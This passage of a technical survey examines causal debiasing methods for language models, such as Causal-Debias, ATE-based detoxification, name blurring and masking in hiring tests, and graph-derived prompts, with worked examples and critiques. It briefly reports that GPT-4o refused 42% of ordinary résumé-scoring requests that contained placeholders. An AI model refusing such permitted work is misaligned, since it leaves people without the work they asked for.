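2. Make a copy of each with the group words swapped.
3. Search outside texts for the sentences most similar to these, by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and add the top k.
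4. Combine the result with the remaining task data.

The outside texts contain 183,060 sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. Zhou and colleagues added them because the task data alone cover too few kinds of people. In their example, the original is "proves once again he hasn't lost his touch", and the retrieved sentence is "sachs is a guy with impressive intelligence and passion". All three versions have the label "positive".

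The retrieved sentence has a different subject and almost entirely different words, so it does not form a counterfactual pair with the original, and any of these differences could change the model's output. Zhou and colleagues also do not explain where the retrieved sentences' labels come from. A Wikipedia sentence has no sentiment label, and for QNLI it would need a matching question.

### The invariant loss

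Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, known as the risk, even if that means relying on pronouns. Invariant risk minimization divides the data into environments and looks for patterns that hold in all of them. In the original version, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, the aim is a representation of the data for which one classifier is the best choice in every environment. Causal-Debias uses demographic groups as environments and penalises differences in risk between them:

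L_invariant = Eₙ[Rₙ] + Varₙ[Rₙ]

L = L_prediction + τ · L_invariant

Rₙ is the risk after do(N = n), for example with all pronouns set to "she". E is the mean over the groups and Var is the variance. L_prediction is the ordinary task loss, and τ sets the weight of the invariant loss.

If the risk is 0.2 for men and 0.4 for women, the mean is 0.30 and the variance is 0.01, so L_invariant is 0.31. If the risk is 0.3 for both, L_invariant is 0.30. Minimizing L_invariant therefore favors the second model, though only slightly unless τ is large.

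A model can have equal risks across groups and still treat the groups differently. Suppose positive reviews are labelled 1 and negative ones 0, the loss is the distance between the model's score and the label, and there are equally many reviews of each kind. If the model gives positive reviews 0.9 with "he" and 0.7 with "she", and negative reviews 0.3 with "he" and 0.1 with "she", the average error is 0.2 for both pronouns. The variance between their risks is therefore zero, although swapping the pronoun changes every score by 0.2. A model that ignores the pronoun and gives positive reviews 0.8 and negative reviews 0.2 has the same L_invariant.

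The paper is ambiguous about what it compares. Its formula uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to compare each prediction with the correct label. But the text describes this distance as measuring agreement between the predictions for the original and altered sentences. A penalty on disagreement between those two predictions would catch the problem.

### Results for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

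The table shows the gender results after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the SEAT score (lower is better), followed by the task score (higher is better). The task score is percentage accuracy for SST-2 and QNLI. For CoLA, it is the Matthews correlation times 100, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Among earlier methods, FairFil has the best SEAT score on BERT.

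| Model and method | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 0.29 / 92.7 | 0.18 / 57.6 | 0.37 / 91.3 |
| BERT, Auto-Debias | 0.38 / 92.1 | 0.32 / 52.9 | 0.24 / 91.1 |
| BERT, FairFil | 0.18 / 91.6 | 0.12 / 56.5 | 0.22 / 90.8 |
| BERT, Causal-Debias | 0.11 / 92.9 | 0.11 / 58.1 | 0.15 / 91.6 |
| ALBERT, untreated | 0.22 / 92.6 | 0.24 / 58.5 | 0.21 / 91.3 |
| ALBERT, Causal-Debias | 0.06 / 92.9 | 0.16 / 57.1 | 0.09 / 91.6 |
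| RoBERTa, untreated | 0.41 / 94.8 | 0.41 / 57.6 | 0.48 / 92.8 |
| RoBERTa, Causal-Debias | 0.09 / 93.9 | 0.17 / 54.1 | 0.06 / 92.9 |

Causal-Debias lowered the gender score in all nine cases. BERT's task scores did not drop, but RoBERTa lost 3.5 points on CoLA and 0.9 on SST-2, and ALBERT lost 1.4 on CoLA. The method also lowered the SEAT score for race in all six cases that Zhou and colleagues tested, for example from 0.30 to 0.11 for BERT on SST-2.

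The gender result for BERT on SST-2 also held on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype better than the other. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. After fine-tuning, BERT preferred it 53.18% of the time without Causal-Debias and 48.94% of the time with it.

It is less clear that the causal part of the method is what reduces bias. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on SST-2 with one component removed at a time. Bias was highest when they left out the retrieved sentences but kept the invariant loss, even higher than with word swaps alone. The retrieved sentences, the least causal component, therefore reduced bias the most. The invariant loss mainly preserved accuracy, which the extra sentences would otherwise have lowered.

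SEAT and CrowS-Pairs also measure associations in the model, while the causal argument is about the task. One could test that argument by running the finished sentiment classifier on both halves of each counterfactual pair and counting how often the answer changes, but Zhou and colleagues do not report this. They warn that low scores do not prove complete success, because bias tests can detect bias but cannot show that it is absent.

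### Finding out which word makes a sentence toxic

Abusive posts often mention the groups they attack, so a toxicity classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. Developers who use that classifier to make a language model less toxic may then teach it to avoid mentioning the group at all. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, short for Causally Fair Language, try to avoid this by estimating the average treatment effect (ATE) of each word on the toxicity score:

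ATE(t) = E over sentences s containing t of [ f(s) − E over t′ of f(s′) ]

Here f is the classifier's score and s′ is the sentence with another word t′ in place of t. A model such as BERT generates the replacements and their probabilities.

In the paper's example, the sentence "Gender1 people are stupid" has a toxicity score of 0.92, where "Gender1" stands for the name of a gender. Masking "Gender1" and replacing it with "Gender2" gives a score of 0.90, and replacing it with "Many" gives 0.86. These average 0.88, so the effect of "Gender1" is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Masking "stupid" and replacing it with "smart" gives 0.04, and replacing it with "beautiful" gives 0.06. These average 0.05, so the effect of "stupid" is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. A word's average treatment effect (ATE) is the average of its effects across all the sentences that contain it.

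A sentence's score is either the largest of its words' ATEs or their sum. If the two effects above were the ATEs, the largest would be 0.87, and the group name would add nothing to it.

Madhavan and colleagues computed the scores once, using three classifiers for abuse, hate and offence, and stored them in a table. This took 45 minutes on one graphics processor. The highest of the three scores was 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim" and 0.05 for "Black", and zero or slightly negative for "Hindu", "African" and "Hispanic". They then fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (350 million). Each model generated about 25 continuations of a toxic prompt, and training penalised those with high scores. They alternated this with ordinary training on non-toxic text to keep the output fluent.

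The choice of replacements affects what the ATE means. Replacing "Gender1" with "Many" removes the reference to gender and lowers the score by 0.06. Replacing it with "Gender2" lowers the score by only 0.02, because the sentence still insults a gender. If a classifier were equally biased against both genders and the masking model usually replaced one with the other, both gender terms would get an ATE near zero.

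To test how much the masking model matters, Madhavan and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with BERT. The ATE changed by more than 0.2 for only 2% of words. But 0.2 is nearly twice the highest ATE they list for any group word, so a group word's ATE could double and still not be counted in that 2%.

### Why an innocent word gets a low score

In *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) prove that, for a simple classifier, the average treatment effect (ATE) of a spurious word is at most 0.25. The classifier scores each word by the share of sentences containing it that people labelled toxic, and gives a sentence the score of its highest-scoring word. A word is spurious if every toxic sentence that contains it also contains a higher-scoring word. The proof assumes that replacement words are less toxic than the words around them.

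In the toxic sentences, a share p of those containing the spurious word, another word sets the score, so replacing the spurious word doesn't change it. In the remaining sentences, a share of 1 − p, replacing it can lower the score by at most p. The ATE is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25. If 90% of the sentences containing a word are toxic, the limit is 0.09, even though the classifier scores the word at 0.9.

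The theorem assumes that the word is innocent, so it can't show which words are. In practice the ATE also inherits some of the classifier's errors, because it measures only how replacing a word changes f, the classifier's score. Madhavan and Wadhawan computed scores from seven classifiers for "African", "Black", "female" and "gay". The classifiers' scores for "gay" ranged from 0.371 to 1.000. Its ATEs were much lower, between 0.107 and 0.217, but they were still the highest of the four words, or tied for highest, with all seven classifiers. Both papers acknowledge that the method reduces this bias without eliminating it.

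### Results on RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence beginnings, some toxic and some not. Madhavan and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts and scored them with Perspective, an outside toxicity classifier. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. The GPT-2 results use the sum of the ATEs and the OPT results use the maximum.

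| Prompts and text scored | GPT-2 | GPT-2 after CFL | OPT | OPT after CFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic prompts, whole text | 0.179 | 0.108 | 0.237 | 0.120 |
| Non-toxic prompts, continuation only | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.327 | 0.199 |
| Toxic prompts, whole text | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Toxic prompts, continuation only | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.717 |

Toxic text became much rarer after non-toxic prompts. There was little change after toxic prompts, and GPT-2's continuations became slightly worse. Better results on toxic prompts have been reported for other methods. PPLM, which steers the model while it generates text, has a figure of 0.49, but on a different subset of prompts. It also takes about 25 seconds per text instead of 0.09.

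None of these figures measures social bias, because none compares groups. BOLD, a collection of prompts about people of different genders, races and religions, comes closer to doing so. Madhavan and colleagues used it to measure how much worse a detoxified model predicts sentences that mention protected groups than the original model does. The decline was smaller with their method than with the earlier detoxification methods in their comparison, though they show this only in a chart. This is evidence that the model can still write about these groups, but not that it writes about them fairly.

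### When the group does matter

Zhou and colleagues point out that what counts as non-causal depends on the task. In coreference, where the task is to find whom a pronoun refers to, the pronoun can be causal. In "Mary told John that she had won", the winner is Mary. Changing "she" to "he" makes the winner John, so a swapped copy with the old label would teach the model a mistake. Swapping the names as well avoids this, although names carry information besides gender.

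Questions of fact and law raise the same problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight sets of questions, 16,000 in all, and in half of them the correct answer depends on the group. One question is about which headpiece a shop that bans headwear may refuse to allow at a job interview. Under American law, the shop may refuse a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 assumed that a fair model treats all groups alike. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular tests of this kind but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

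Wang and colleagues also tried four prompts that tell a model to be unbiased. In nearly every case, the prompts made the models worse at recognising real differences. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither sex. Wang and colleagues did not test word swaps, but training a model on swapped copies of such questions with unchanged labels would teach it the same error directly.

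Toxicity can depend on the group too. One of Wang and colleagues' question sets counts an assumption as more harmful if it fits a stereotype, such as assuming that a Muslim, rather than an atheist, is a terrorist. Wang and colleagues accept that people may disagree with that judgement. A table with one score per word cannot represent the extra harm, which comes from the combination of words. The same is true of the harm in "women belong in the kitchen", which contains no toxic word.

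A possible remedy is to decide first whether the group matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, make that decision before answering the value-based half of these question sets. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, the models recognized relevant differences better this way than with any of four other ways of prompting. A word-swapping method would need a similar decision for each sentence before copying its label.

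### Criteria for a valid text intervention

Even when the group is irrelevant to the answer, a careless edit can change something else that matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, set out three criteria for an edit that is supposed to change only one variable:

- Effectiveness: the new text clearly has the intended value, for example it clearly contradicts a stereotype.
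- Precision: the edit leaves the topic, the tone and all other details alone.
- Consistency: the versions under comparison involve equal amounts of editing.

Swapping "he" and "she" usually meets all three criteria. The sentences that Causal-Debias retrieves fail on precision. In Causally Fair Language, a replacement such as "Gender2" fails on effectiveness if the aim is to remove the group from the sentence.

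Zhang and colleagues applied the criteria to reading comprehension, in a dataset of more than 11,000 entries on gender, age, religion, disability and social class. In one story, two neighbours receive bad news, and one has to calm the other, who is about to break a coffee table. One neighbour has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and the other has wavy hair. The story contradicts a stereotype if the neighbour with wavy hair is the violent one, and fits it if the two descriptions are swapped. In a neutral version, both neighbours have the same attribute. The model has to choose who reacted violently from the two neighbours and two bystanders. The story always contains the answer, so the stereotype is irrelevant by design.

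All seven models made the most mistakes on stories that contradict a stereotype and the fewest on stories that fit one. Testing each model on five kinds of bias and three pairs of versions gave 105 comparisons, of which 85 were statistically significant under McNemar's test. This test takes the stories that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other, and checks whether errors are more common in one version. Between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped stories, 32 of 35 differences were significant. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not measure their size. GPT-4o-mini kept its error rate below 6% in all versions, while Llama 3.2 exceeded 20%.

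Changing the stereotype affected how often the models picked the wrong neighbour, an error that Zhang and colleagues call an unfairness hallucination. It had no significant effect on how often they picked a bystander. The models were almost as confident in unfairness hallucinations as in correct answers, so a check for low confidence would miss many of them.

The comparisons with the neutral stories are weaker evidence. Giving both neighbours the same attribute removes the stereotype but also removes a detail that tells them apart, which may itself affect the number of errors. The direct comparison avoids this problem because both versions contain the same two descriptions. It is good evidence that group words influence models even where they should be irrelevant, which is the situation Causal-Debias is meant for.

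### Later approaches to returning bias

Some later methods debias a model after fine-tuning instead of during it. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) introduces *BiasUnlearn*, which works on models that have already learned to follow instructions. Developers can train the fine-tuned model directly or transfer the weight changes from another debiased model. Performance on other tasks stayed close to that of the original model. The paper also reports that training on swapped text works well on particular datasets or kinds of bias but generalises poorly to others.

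Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, change the training objective and do without word lists. Their starting point is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the group that does worst instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], with (x, y) from group g

θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. The groups are kinds of bias, such as gender, race and religion, not groups of people. A second network sorts the sentences into hidden groups, giving extra weight to kinds of bias with few examples, and training concentrates on the largest losses in each group. The method still requires knowing which kind of bias each sentence is about. Nothing in the objective requires the model to treat men and women alike, so the evidence that the method reduces bias has to come from experiments.

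Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to fill in masked words in 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. They tested it on StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to an anti-stereotyped one, with 50% as the ideal. Ordinary training on these sentences gave 59.15%, Causal-Debias 52.91% and RobustDebias 52.25%. But Causal-Debias chose a meaningful completion over a nonsensical one only 74.85% of the time, compared with 85.35% for RobustDebias. Causal-Debias's SEAT score for gender was 0.38, much higher than the 0.11 to 0.15 that Zhou and colleagues reported for BERT, although the fine-tuning may have differed. On CrowS-Pairs for race, Causal-Debias did better than RobustDebias, with 52.89% against 56.67%.

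Gandhi and colleagues also trained models in two phases, first on gender, race and religion and then on three other kinds of bias. The results were about the same as when they trained on all six together, so the second phase did not bring back the earlier bias. But both phases used sentences written to expose bias. Gandhi and colleagues did not then fine-tune a RobustDebias model on an ordinary task such as SST-2, where Zhou and colleagues had seen bias return.

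## Replacing names before the model can use them

Developers can swap "he" and "she" and change little else in a sentence, but personal names are harder to swap because they also suggest age, class and ethnicity. "Emily" usually signals a woman, and it is hard to find a man's name that matches it in those other respects. Developers can instead partly obscure the name or hide it, so that it gives the model less information about the person.

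Researchers who use names to signal gender or ethnicity need names that signal it strongly, and enough of them that no single name represents a whole group. For an experiment in Japanese, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, chose 12 men's and 12 women's names by their last sound and last written character, the combination that was the strongest sign of gender in an earlier study of 15,058 Japanese names. Every applicant had the surname Sato, the most common in Japan. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, took most of their first names from American birth records and most surnames from census lists, and used at least 670 different full names for each group. They note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, so even a large pool doesn't isolate ethnicity.

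### The Bill Gates example

The causal argument for replacing names comes from *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023). Entity bias is a model's tendency to answer from what it has memorised about a person, place or company instead of from the text it is given. The study measured these factual shortcuts, not social bias, and none of its tests compares groups of people.

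In one example, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether it describes Gates as a founder or a visitor. GPT-3.5 answered "founder", which is true of Gates but is not what the sentence is about. They then replaced both names with placeholders and told the model that the person could be Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and the company Google, Microsoft or Meta. This time GPT-3.5 answered "visitor".

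The intervention takes place at the input layer, M, which lies between the text and the rest of the model. In an open model, M is the layer that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. If the vectors in M no longer identify Gates, later layers can't retrieve facts about Gates from them. In a closed model, developers can't access the vectors, so the prompt is used as M.

### Two ways to blur a name

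For open models, the method works on the vectors:

1. For each token in a name, find the k tokens with the closest vectors. The main experiments used k = 3.
2. Form the convex hull of the original vector and its neighbours, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
3. During training, replace the original vector with a random point in the hull.
4. When the trained model is in use, replace the vector with the centre of the hull.

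In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for "business leader" and the second for "connected with Microsoft". Gates is (1, 0.9), and Jobs and Bezos are both (1, 0). If the centre is the average of the three, it is (1, 0.3), which keeps the full "business leader" value they share but only a third of Gates's Microsoft value.

The models in the experiments had vectors for tokens rather than whole names, so the neighbours are less predictable. The tokens closest to "Gates" could include ordinary words related to gates.

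For closed models, the method has four steps:

1. Replace each name in the text with a placeholder.
2. Ask the model for similar names. The experiments used two.
3. Define the placeholder as any one of the original and the similar names, in shuffled order.
4. Put this definition before the altered text and question, and ask for the answer.

The original name is still in the prompt, but nothing directly identifies which of the three it is. The shuffling matters because GPT-3.5 gave memorised answers much more often when the original person and company had the same position in their lists, presumably by matching the two.

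### Results on relation extraction and reading comprehension

Wang and colleagues tested the open version with RoBERTa on relation extraction, where the model identifies the relation between two entities in a sentence, and with SpanBERT on reading comprehension. Each task had an ordinary test set and a shifted one with substitute names, where memorised facts help little. They report F1 for relation extraction and the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one for reading comprehension.

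| Method | Relations, ordinary | Relations, shifted | Reading, ordinary | Reading, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masking every name | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Substituting random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Convex hull | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

The convex hull has the best results on both shifted sets and loses little on the ordinary ones. In reading comprehension, however, Wang and colleagues applied their method to training data in which they had already substituted the answers, and substitution alone brought 7.7 of the 9.1 points gained.

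Stating in the input what type of thing each name referred to was simpler and also worked well on relation extraction. With this change alone, RoBERTa scored 68.9 on the shifted set, slightly more than the convex hull method scored without the type information. Combining the two added another 2.9 points.

The closed version used GPT-3.5 and texts that contradicted what the model had memorised. Without special task instructions, its exact-match score in reading comprehension was 20.5 points higher than that of the best alternative prompt. Leaving the placeholders undefined completely stopped GPT-3.5 from giving memorised answers, but cut the F1 score for relation extraction from 71.8 to 37.9. Relation extraction requires some of the information in a name. For example, distinguishing "born in this city" from "born in this country" requires knowing whether the name belongs to a city or a country.

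### Two graphs that fit the same data

The causal argument has three variables: the text X, the name E and the answer Y. Both X and E influence Y. Wang and colleagues allow for two possibilities about the remaining arrow. If the writer had the name in mind and wrote the text around it, then E → X and the name is a confounder. If the writer chose the name to suit the text, then X → E and the name is a mediator. They call the two graphs equivalent because both describe the same joint distribution:

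P(E) · P(X | E) · P(Y | X, E) = P(X, E, Y) = P(X) · P(E | X) · P(Y | X, E)

This is correct for observations, as it was for the two versions of the nurse example, and Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, provide a general criterion for such cases. But Wang and colleagues go on to use a single backdoor formula for both graphs:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ P(Y | x, e) · P(e)

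In the confounder graph, do(X = x) removes the arrow E → X, so the name keeps its overall distribution P(e) and the formula is right. In the mediator graph, there is no arrow into X to delete. The name still depends on the text, which gives

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ P(Y | x, e) · P(e | x) = P(Y | x)

Suppose half of all sentences in a collection name a company founder, but only 20% of the sentences with "went to" do. Among sentences with "went to", the answer is "founder" 60% of the time when the name is a founder's and 10% of the time otherwise. With the same data, the probability of "founder" under do("went to") depends on whether the name is a confounder or a mediator. If it is a confounder, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If it is a mediator, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

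The backdoor criterion already rules out adjusting for a mediator. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (2019) gives the test Wang and colleagues would have needed. Two graphs are equivalent under an intervention only if they remain equivalent after one deletes the arrows into the variable being set. Here, deleting those arrows separates X from E in the confounder graph but leaves them connected in the mediator graph. Researchers could therefore distinguish the graphs by experiment, for example by randomly assigning the wording of sentences and checking whether writers then choose different names.

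The formula does correctly give a different quantity in both graphs. If the text is set to x and the name is drawn at random from P(e) regardless of the text, the probability of "founder" is 0.35 in either graph. This quantity is arguably closer to what debiasing needs, since the aim is to stop the name from adding its own clue. The method doesn't compute it either, because it draws replacements from the original name's neighbours rather than from all names.

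Defining X as the raw input is also a problem, because the raw input already contains the name. A sentence about Bill Gates can't be combined with a different name and still be the same sentence, so P(Y | x, e) is undefined for every other name. The formula makes sense only if X is the sentence with the name left blank.

These points don't weaken the practical case for intervening at M, because that case depends on how the model computes its answer, not on how people write.

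### Why similar names would preserve gender

The method would need changes to work against social bias. It deliberately keeps what a name has in common with its neighbours, and the neighbours of a woman's name are likely to be mostly other women's names. The centre of the hull would then still indicate a woman, as would a prompt that defines an applicant as "Emily, Sarah or Anne". To hide gender, the neighbours would have to include men's names, or the placeholder would have to stay undefined. An undefined placeholder should do less harm in hiring than in relation extraction, because a recruiter doesn't need a name to know that the applicant is a person.

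### Hiring tests with the name removed

Studies of hiring disagree about which group models favour, and the result can depend on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT was more likely to hire a candidate with a woman's name and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her than for a man with the same résumé. Correcting the bias by removing the name doesn't require knowing which group the model favours.

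Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average, and an instruction to ignore gender made no significant difference. The researchers then used a filter to replace every name with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyse, the filter reduced the 0.139-point advantage for women by 0.135 points.

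The design almost guaranteed this result. Once the names were gone, the man's and the woman's versions of each résumé were identical, so any remaining gap had to be noise. About 17% of these pairs received different scores, even at the setting meant to make the output repeatable. The result confirms that the name was the only sign of gender in these prompts.

The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained placeholders, which Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute to a conflict with its content safety filter. Removing names can also shift scores for everyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless controls and found that some models scored résumés lower when they included a name, whether a man's or a woman's, while others scored them higher. Hoffstedde and colleagues found no such general shift, but an employer who masked only some applicants'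 names could introduce a new inequality.

### Other details that reveal the group

In a causal graph of job applicants, gender and ethnicity influence the name, but they may also influence hobbies, languages, colleges and writing style. Replacing the name with a placeholder cuts only the path through the name.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the other paths on résumés without names. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders, for a total of 4,100 résumés. Models could identify ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with scores of at least 0.911. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but gender took several clues. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for gender rose from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774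 after adding activities, 0.861 after adding volunteering and 0.980 after adding hobbies.

Group differences in hiring also persisted. When 18 models compared each résumé with its neutral version, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Résumés suggesting a Chinese man did best, and those suggesting Indian applicants did worst. When models scored the résumés separately, those suggesting men ranked higher than those suggesting women in all four ethnic groups.

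Some of the added details could matter for a job. For example, a robotics club may be a better sign of technical interest than a baking hobby. Tan and colleagues reply that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a separate test, the résumés differed only in the stated language, which none of the jobs required, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models. However, the researchers chose details that were recognisable stereotypes, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to what happens with ordinary applications.

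A single line can signal race even on an anonymised résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college's alumni network to such résumés. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown and Emory), in the same two cities and of broadly similar standing. When given a realistic description of the employer, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The Singapore results showed the opposite pattern, with minorities doing worst. College may signal more than race, but editing the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

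Keita and colleagues estimated how much of a gender gap in salary estimates comes from the name and how much from the rest of the résumé. In their main experiment, five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in men's and women's versions, and the estimates for the men's versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher. The versions differed in the header (name, title and pronouns) and in descriptions such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. For 300 of the résumés, the researchers then combined each header with each set of descriptions.

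When the description was the same, a man's header raised the salary significantly in four of eight combinations of model and recruiter role. In those four, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The male descriptions raised the salary in all eight. A filter that removed only the header would therefore have left much of the gap. It is harder to say how much would remain in real applications, because the researchers assigned the descriptions by stereotype, and a phrase like "technical lead" may itself be a reason for higher pay.

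### Which details to hide

Hiding every detail that correlates with a group would also hide qualifications. Speaking Tamil, for example, may reveal ethnicity but also be useful at work. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) treat name and address as proxy variables, and education and experience as legitimate qualifications. They built 60,884 résumés from American population statistics, so that these characteristics vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They then estimated the effect of gender and race through the proxies and through the qualifications. In 53 of 120 cases, both had a significant effect on the score.

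Yu and colleagues also report a significant direct effect, meaning one that bypasses all four variables, in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's group. They conclude that the models inferred the group from details such as the name and used it. But an effect that works through the name is by definition not direct. Fixed rules generated the résumés from the recorded variables, so gender and race seem to have had no other way to reach the model.

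A likely explanation is that the estimation method merges variables with many values into broader categories. If it puts men's and women's names in the same category, an effect of the name will look like a direct effect. Masking the name would then remove more of the gap than the published breakdown implies. Running the models on résumés without names would have settled this, but Yu and colleagues did not do so.

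### When the name has already shaped the text

Many applicants now use a language model to write their résumés, and the model's input may include their name. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 names, half German and half Turkish. They then deleted the names from the résumés, converted gendered job titles to a common form and trained a simple classifier to predict the gender of the deleted name from the remaining words.

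The classifier identified gender correctly for 82.5% of résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy in telling German names from Turkish ones was close to chance, at 50.0% and 52.1%. The best clue to gender was the neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist), which both models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered term for specialist, and Gemini more often used "Profi". The researchers had merged the male and female forms of the gendered term, "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", but left "Fachkraft" separate. Merging all three would remove that clue, but probably not all the others.

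Leininger and colleagues measured whether gender was recoverable, but not whether it affected anyone's chances of being hired. Still, deleting the name came too late because the name had already influenced the choice of words, which is the problem Kilbertus and colleagues described for proxies. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when they ask a model to write a résumé. They can add the name afterwards.

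## Prompts derived from a causal graph

Developers can also leave the names in a text and add instructions or facts to the prompt. This works on closed models because it requires no access to their parameters. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a causal graph to choose what to add, and tested the prompts on gender, race and other group characteristics. Other researchers use the model's written reasoning as a mediator between the prompt and the answer. They also call their aim debiasing, but their tests cover mathematics, reading and fact-checking, and none compares social groups.

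### Selection as a source of bias

In causal inference, selection means that a case's chance of entering the data depends on its characteristics. Selection can make two variables correlate even if neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

Li and colleagues give the example of hospital records. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Of 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only the first and 90 have only the second. Among the 190 patients, 10% of those with the first disease also have the second. Every patient without the first disease has the second, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. Someone who looked only at the hospital's records might conclude that the first disease protects against the second.

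Li and colleagues explain gender stereotypes in training text the same way. They imagine an ideally diverse collection of texts, written without any history of discrimination, in which gender and occupation are unrelated. The real training text is a subset of this collection in which "CEO" appears more often with men and "secretary" with women. In their graph, gender and occupation each have an arrow into a selection variable S, but no arrow connects them to each other.

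No one can sample the imaginary collection, so the absence of an arrow from gender to occupation is an assumption. It is also historically doubtful. If employers refused to hire women as engineers, then gender did influence occupation, and texts about engineers partly reflect that. This matters little for the prompts, however, because a model can learn the same correlation whether or not gender influenced occupation.

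### Two paths from gender to the answer

A second graph describes the model, with its internal representations as nodes:

occupation → neutral fact ← situation

gender → gendered text

neutral fact → answer ← gendered text

The neutral fact also influences the gendered text. For example, the task might be to decide who "she" is in a sentence about a driver who gives a teacher a lift, "but she had an accident on the way". The gendered text is this sentence with its pronoun, and the neutral fact is that the person driving is more likely to have the accident.

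Gender can affect the answer directly through the gendered text. It can also affect the answer through the neutral fact, because selection in the training text has linked gender with occupations and situations. The model's representation of what drivers and teachers do may therefore depend on gender even when no pronoun is present.

Li and colleagues treat the prompt as a second selection rather than a do-operation, since a user cannot set a closed model's internal representations. The second selection can cancel a correlation, just as the first created one, and it takes effect when the model has "properly considered" the prompt. They derive three strategies, each meant to make part of the graph independent of gender.

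| Strategy | What should become independent of gender | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The neutral fact | State that the driver having an accident is more likely than the teacher having one, then ask who "she" is |
| II | Occupation and situation | "Assume male and female are equally represented in drivers and in teachers." |
| III | The gendered text | "Do not answer the question using gender information." |

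They prove that if all three strategies fully succeed, the answer is independent of gender. Full success is a strong assumption, because the third strategy, for example, would require the model's representation of a sentence containing "she" to be unrelated to gender.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that the neutral fact and the gendered text are each independent of gender, but the answer can depend on the two in combination, so the theorem needs them to be jointly independent of gender. For example, suppose each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time for both men and women, but the two values always match for women and never match for men. Neither value reveals gender by itself, but an answer that depends on whether they match reveals it completely.

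### Results on WinoBias

Li and colleagues combine the first two strategies in a method called Dual Directional Prompting (DDP):

1. Replace the pronoun with each occupation in turn, which gives two sentences without gender.
2. Ask the model which sentence is more likely in real life.
3. Put its answer into a new prompt, with a statement that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female.
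4. Ask the original question.

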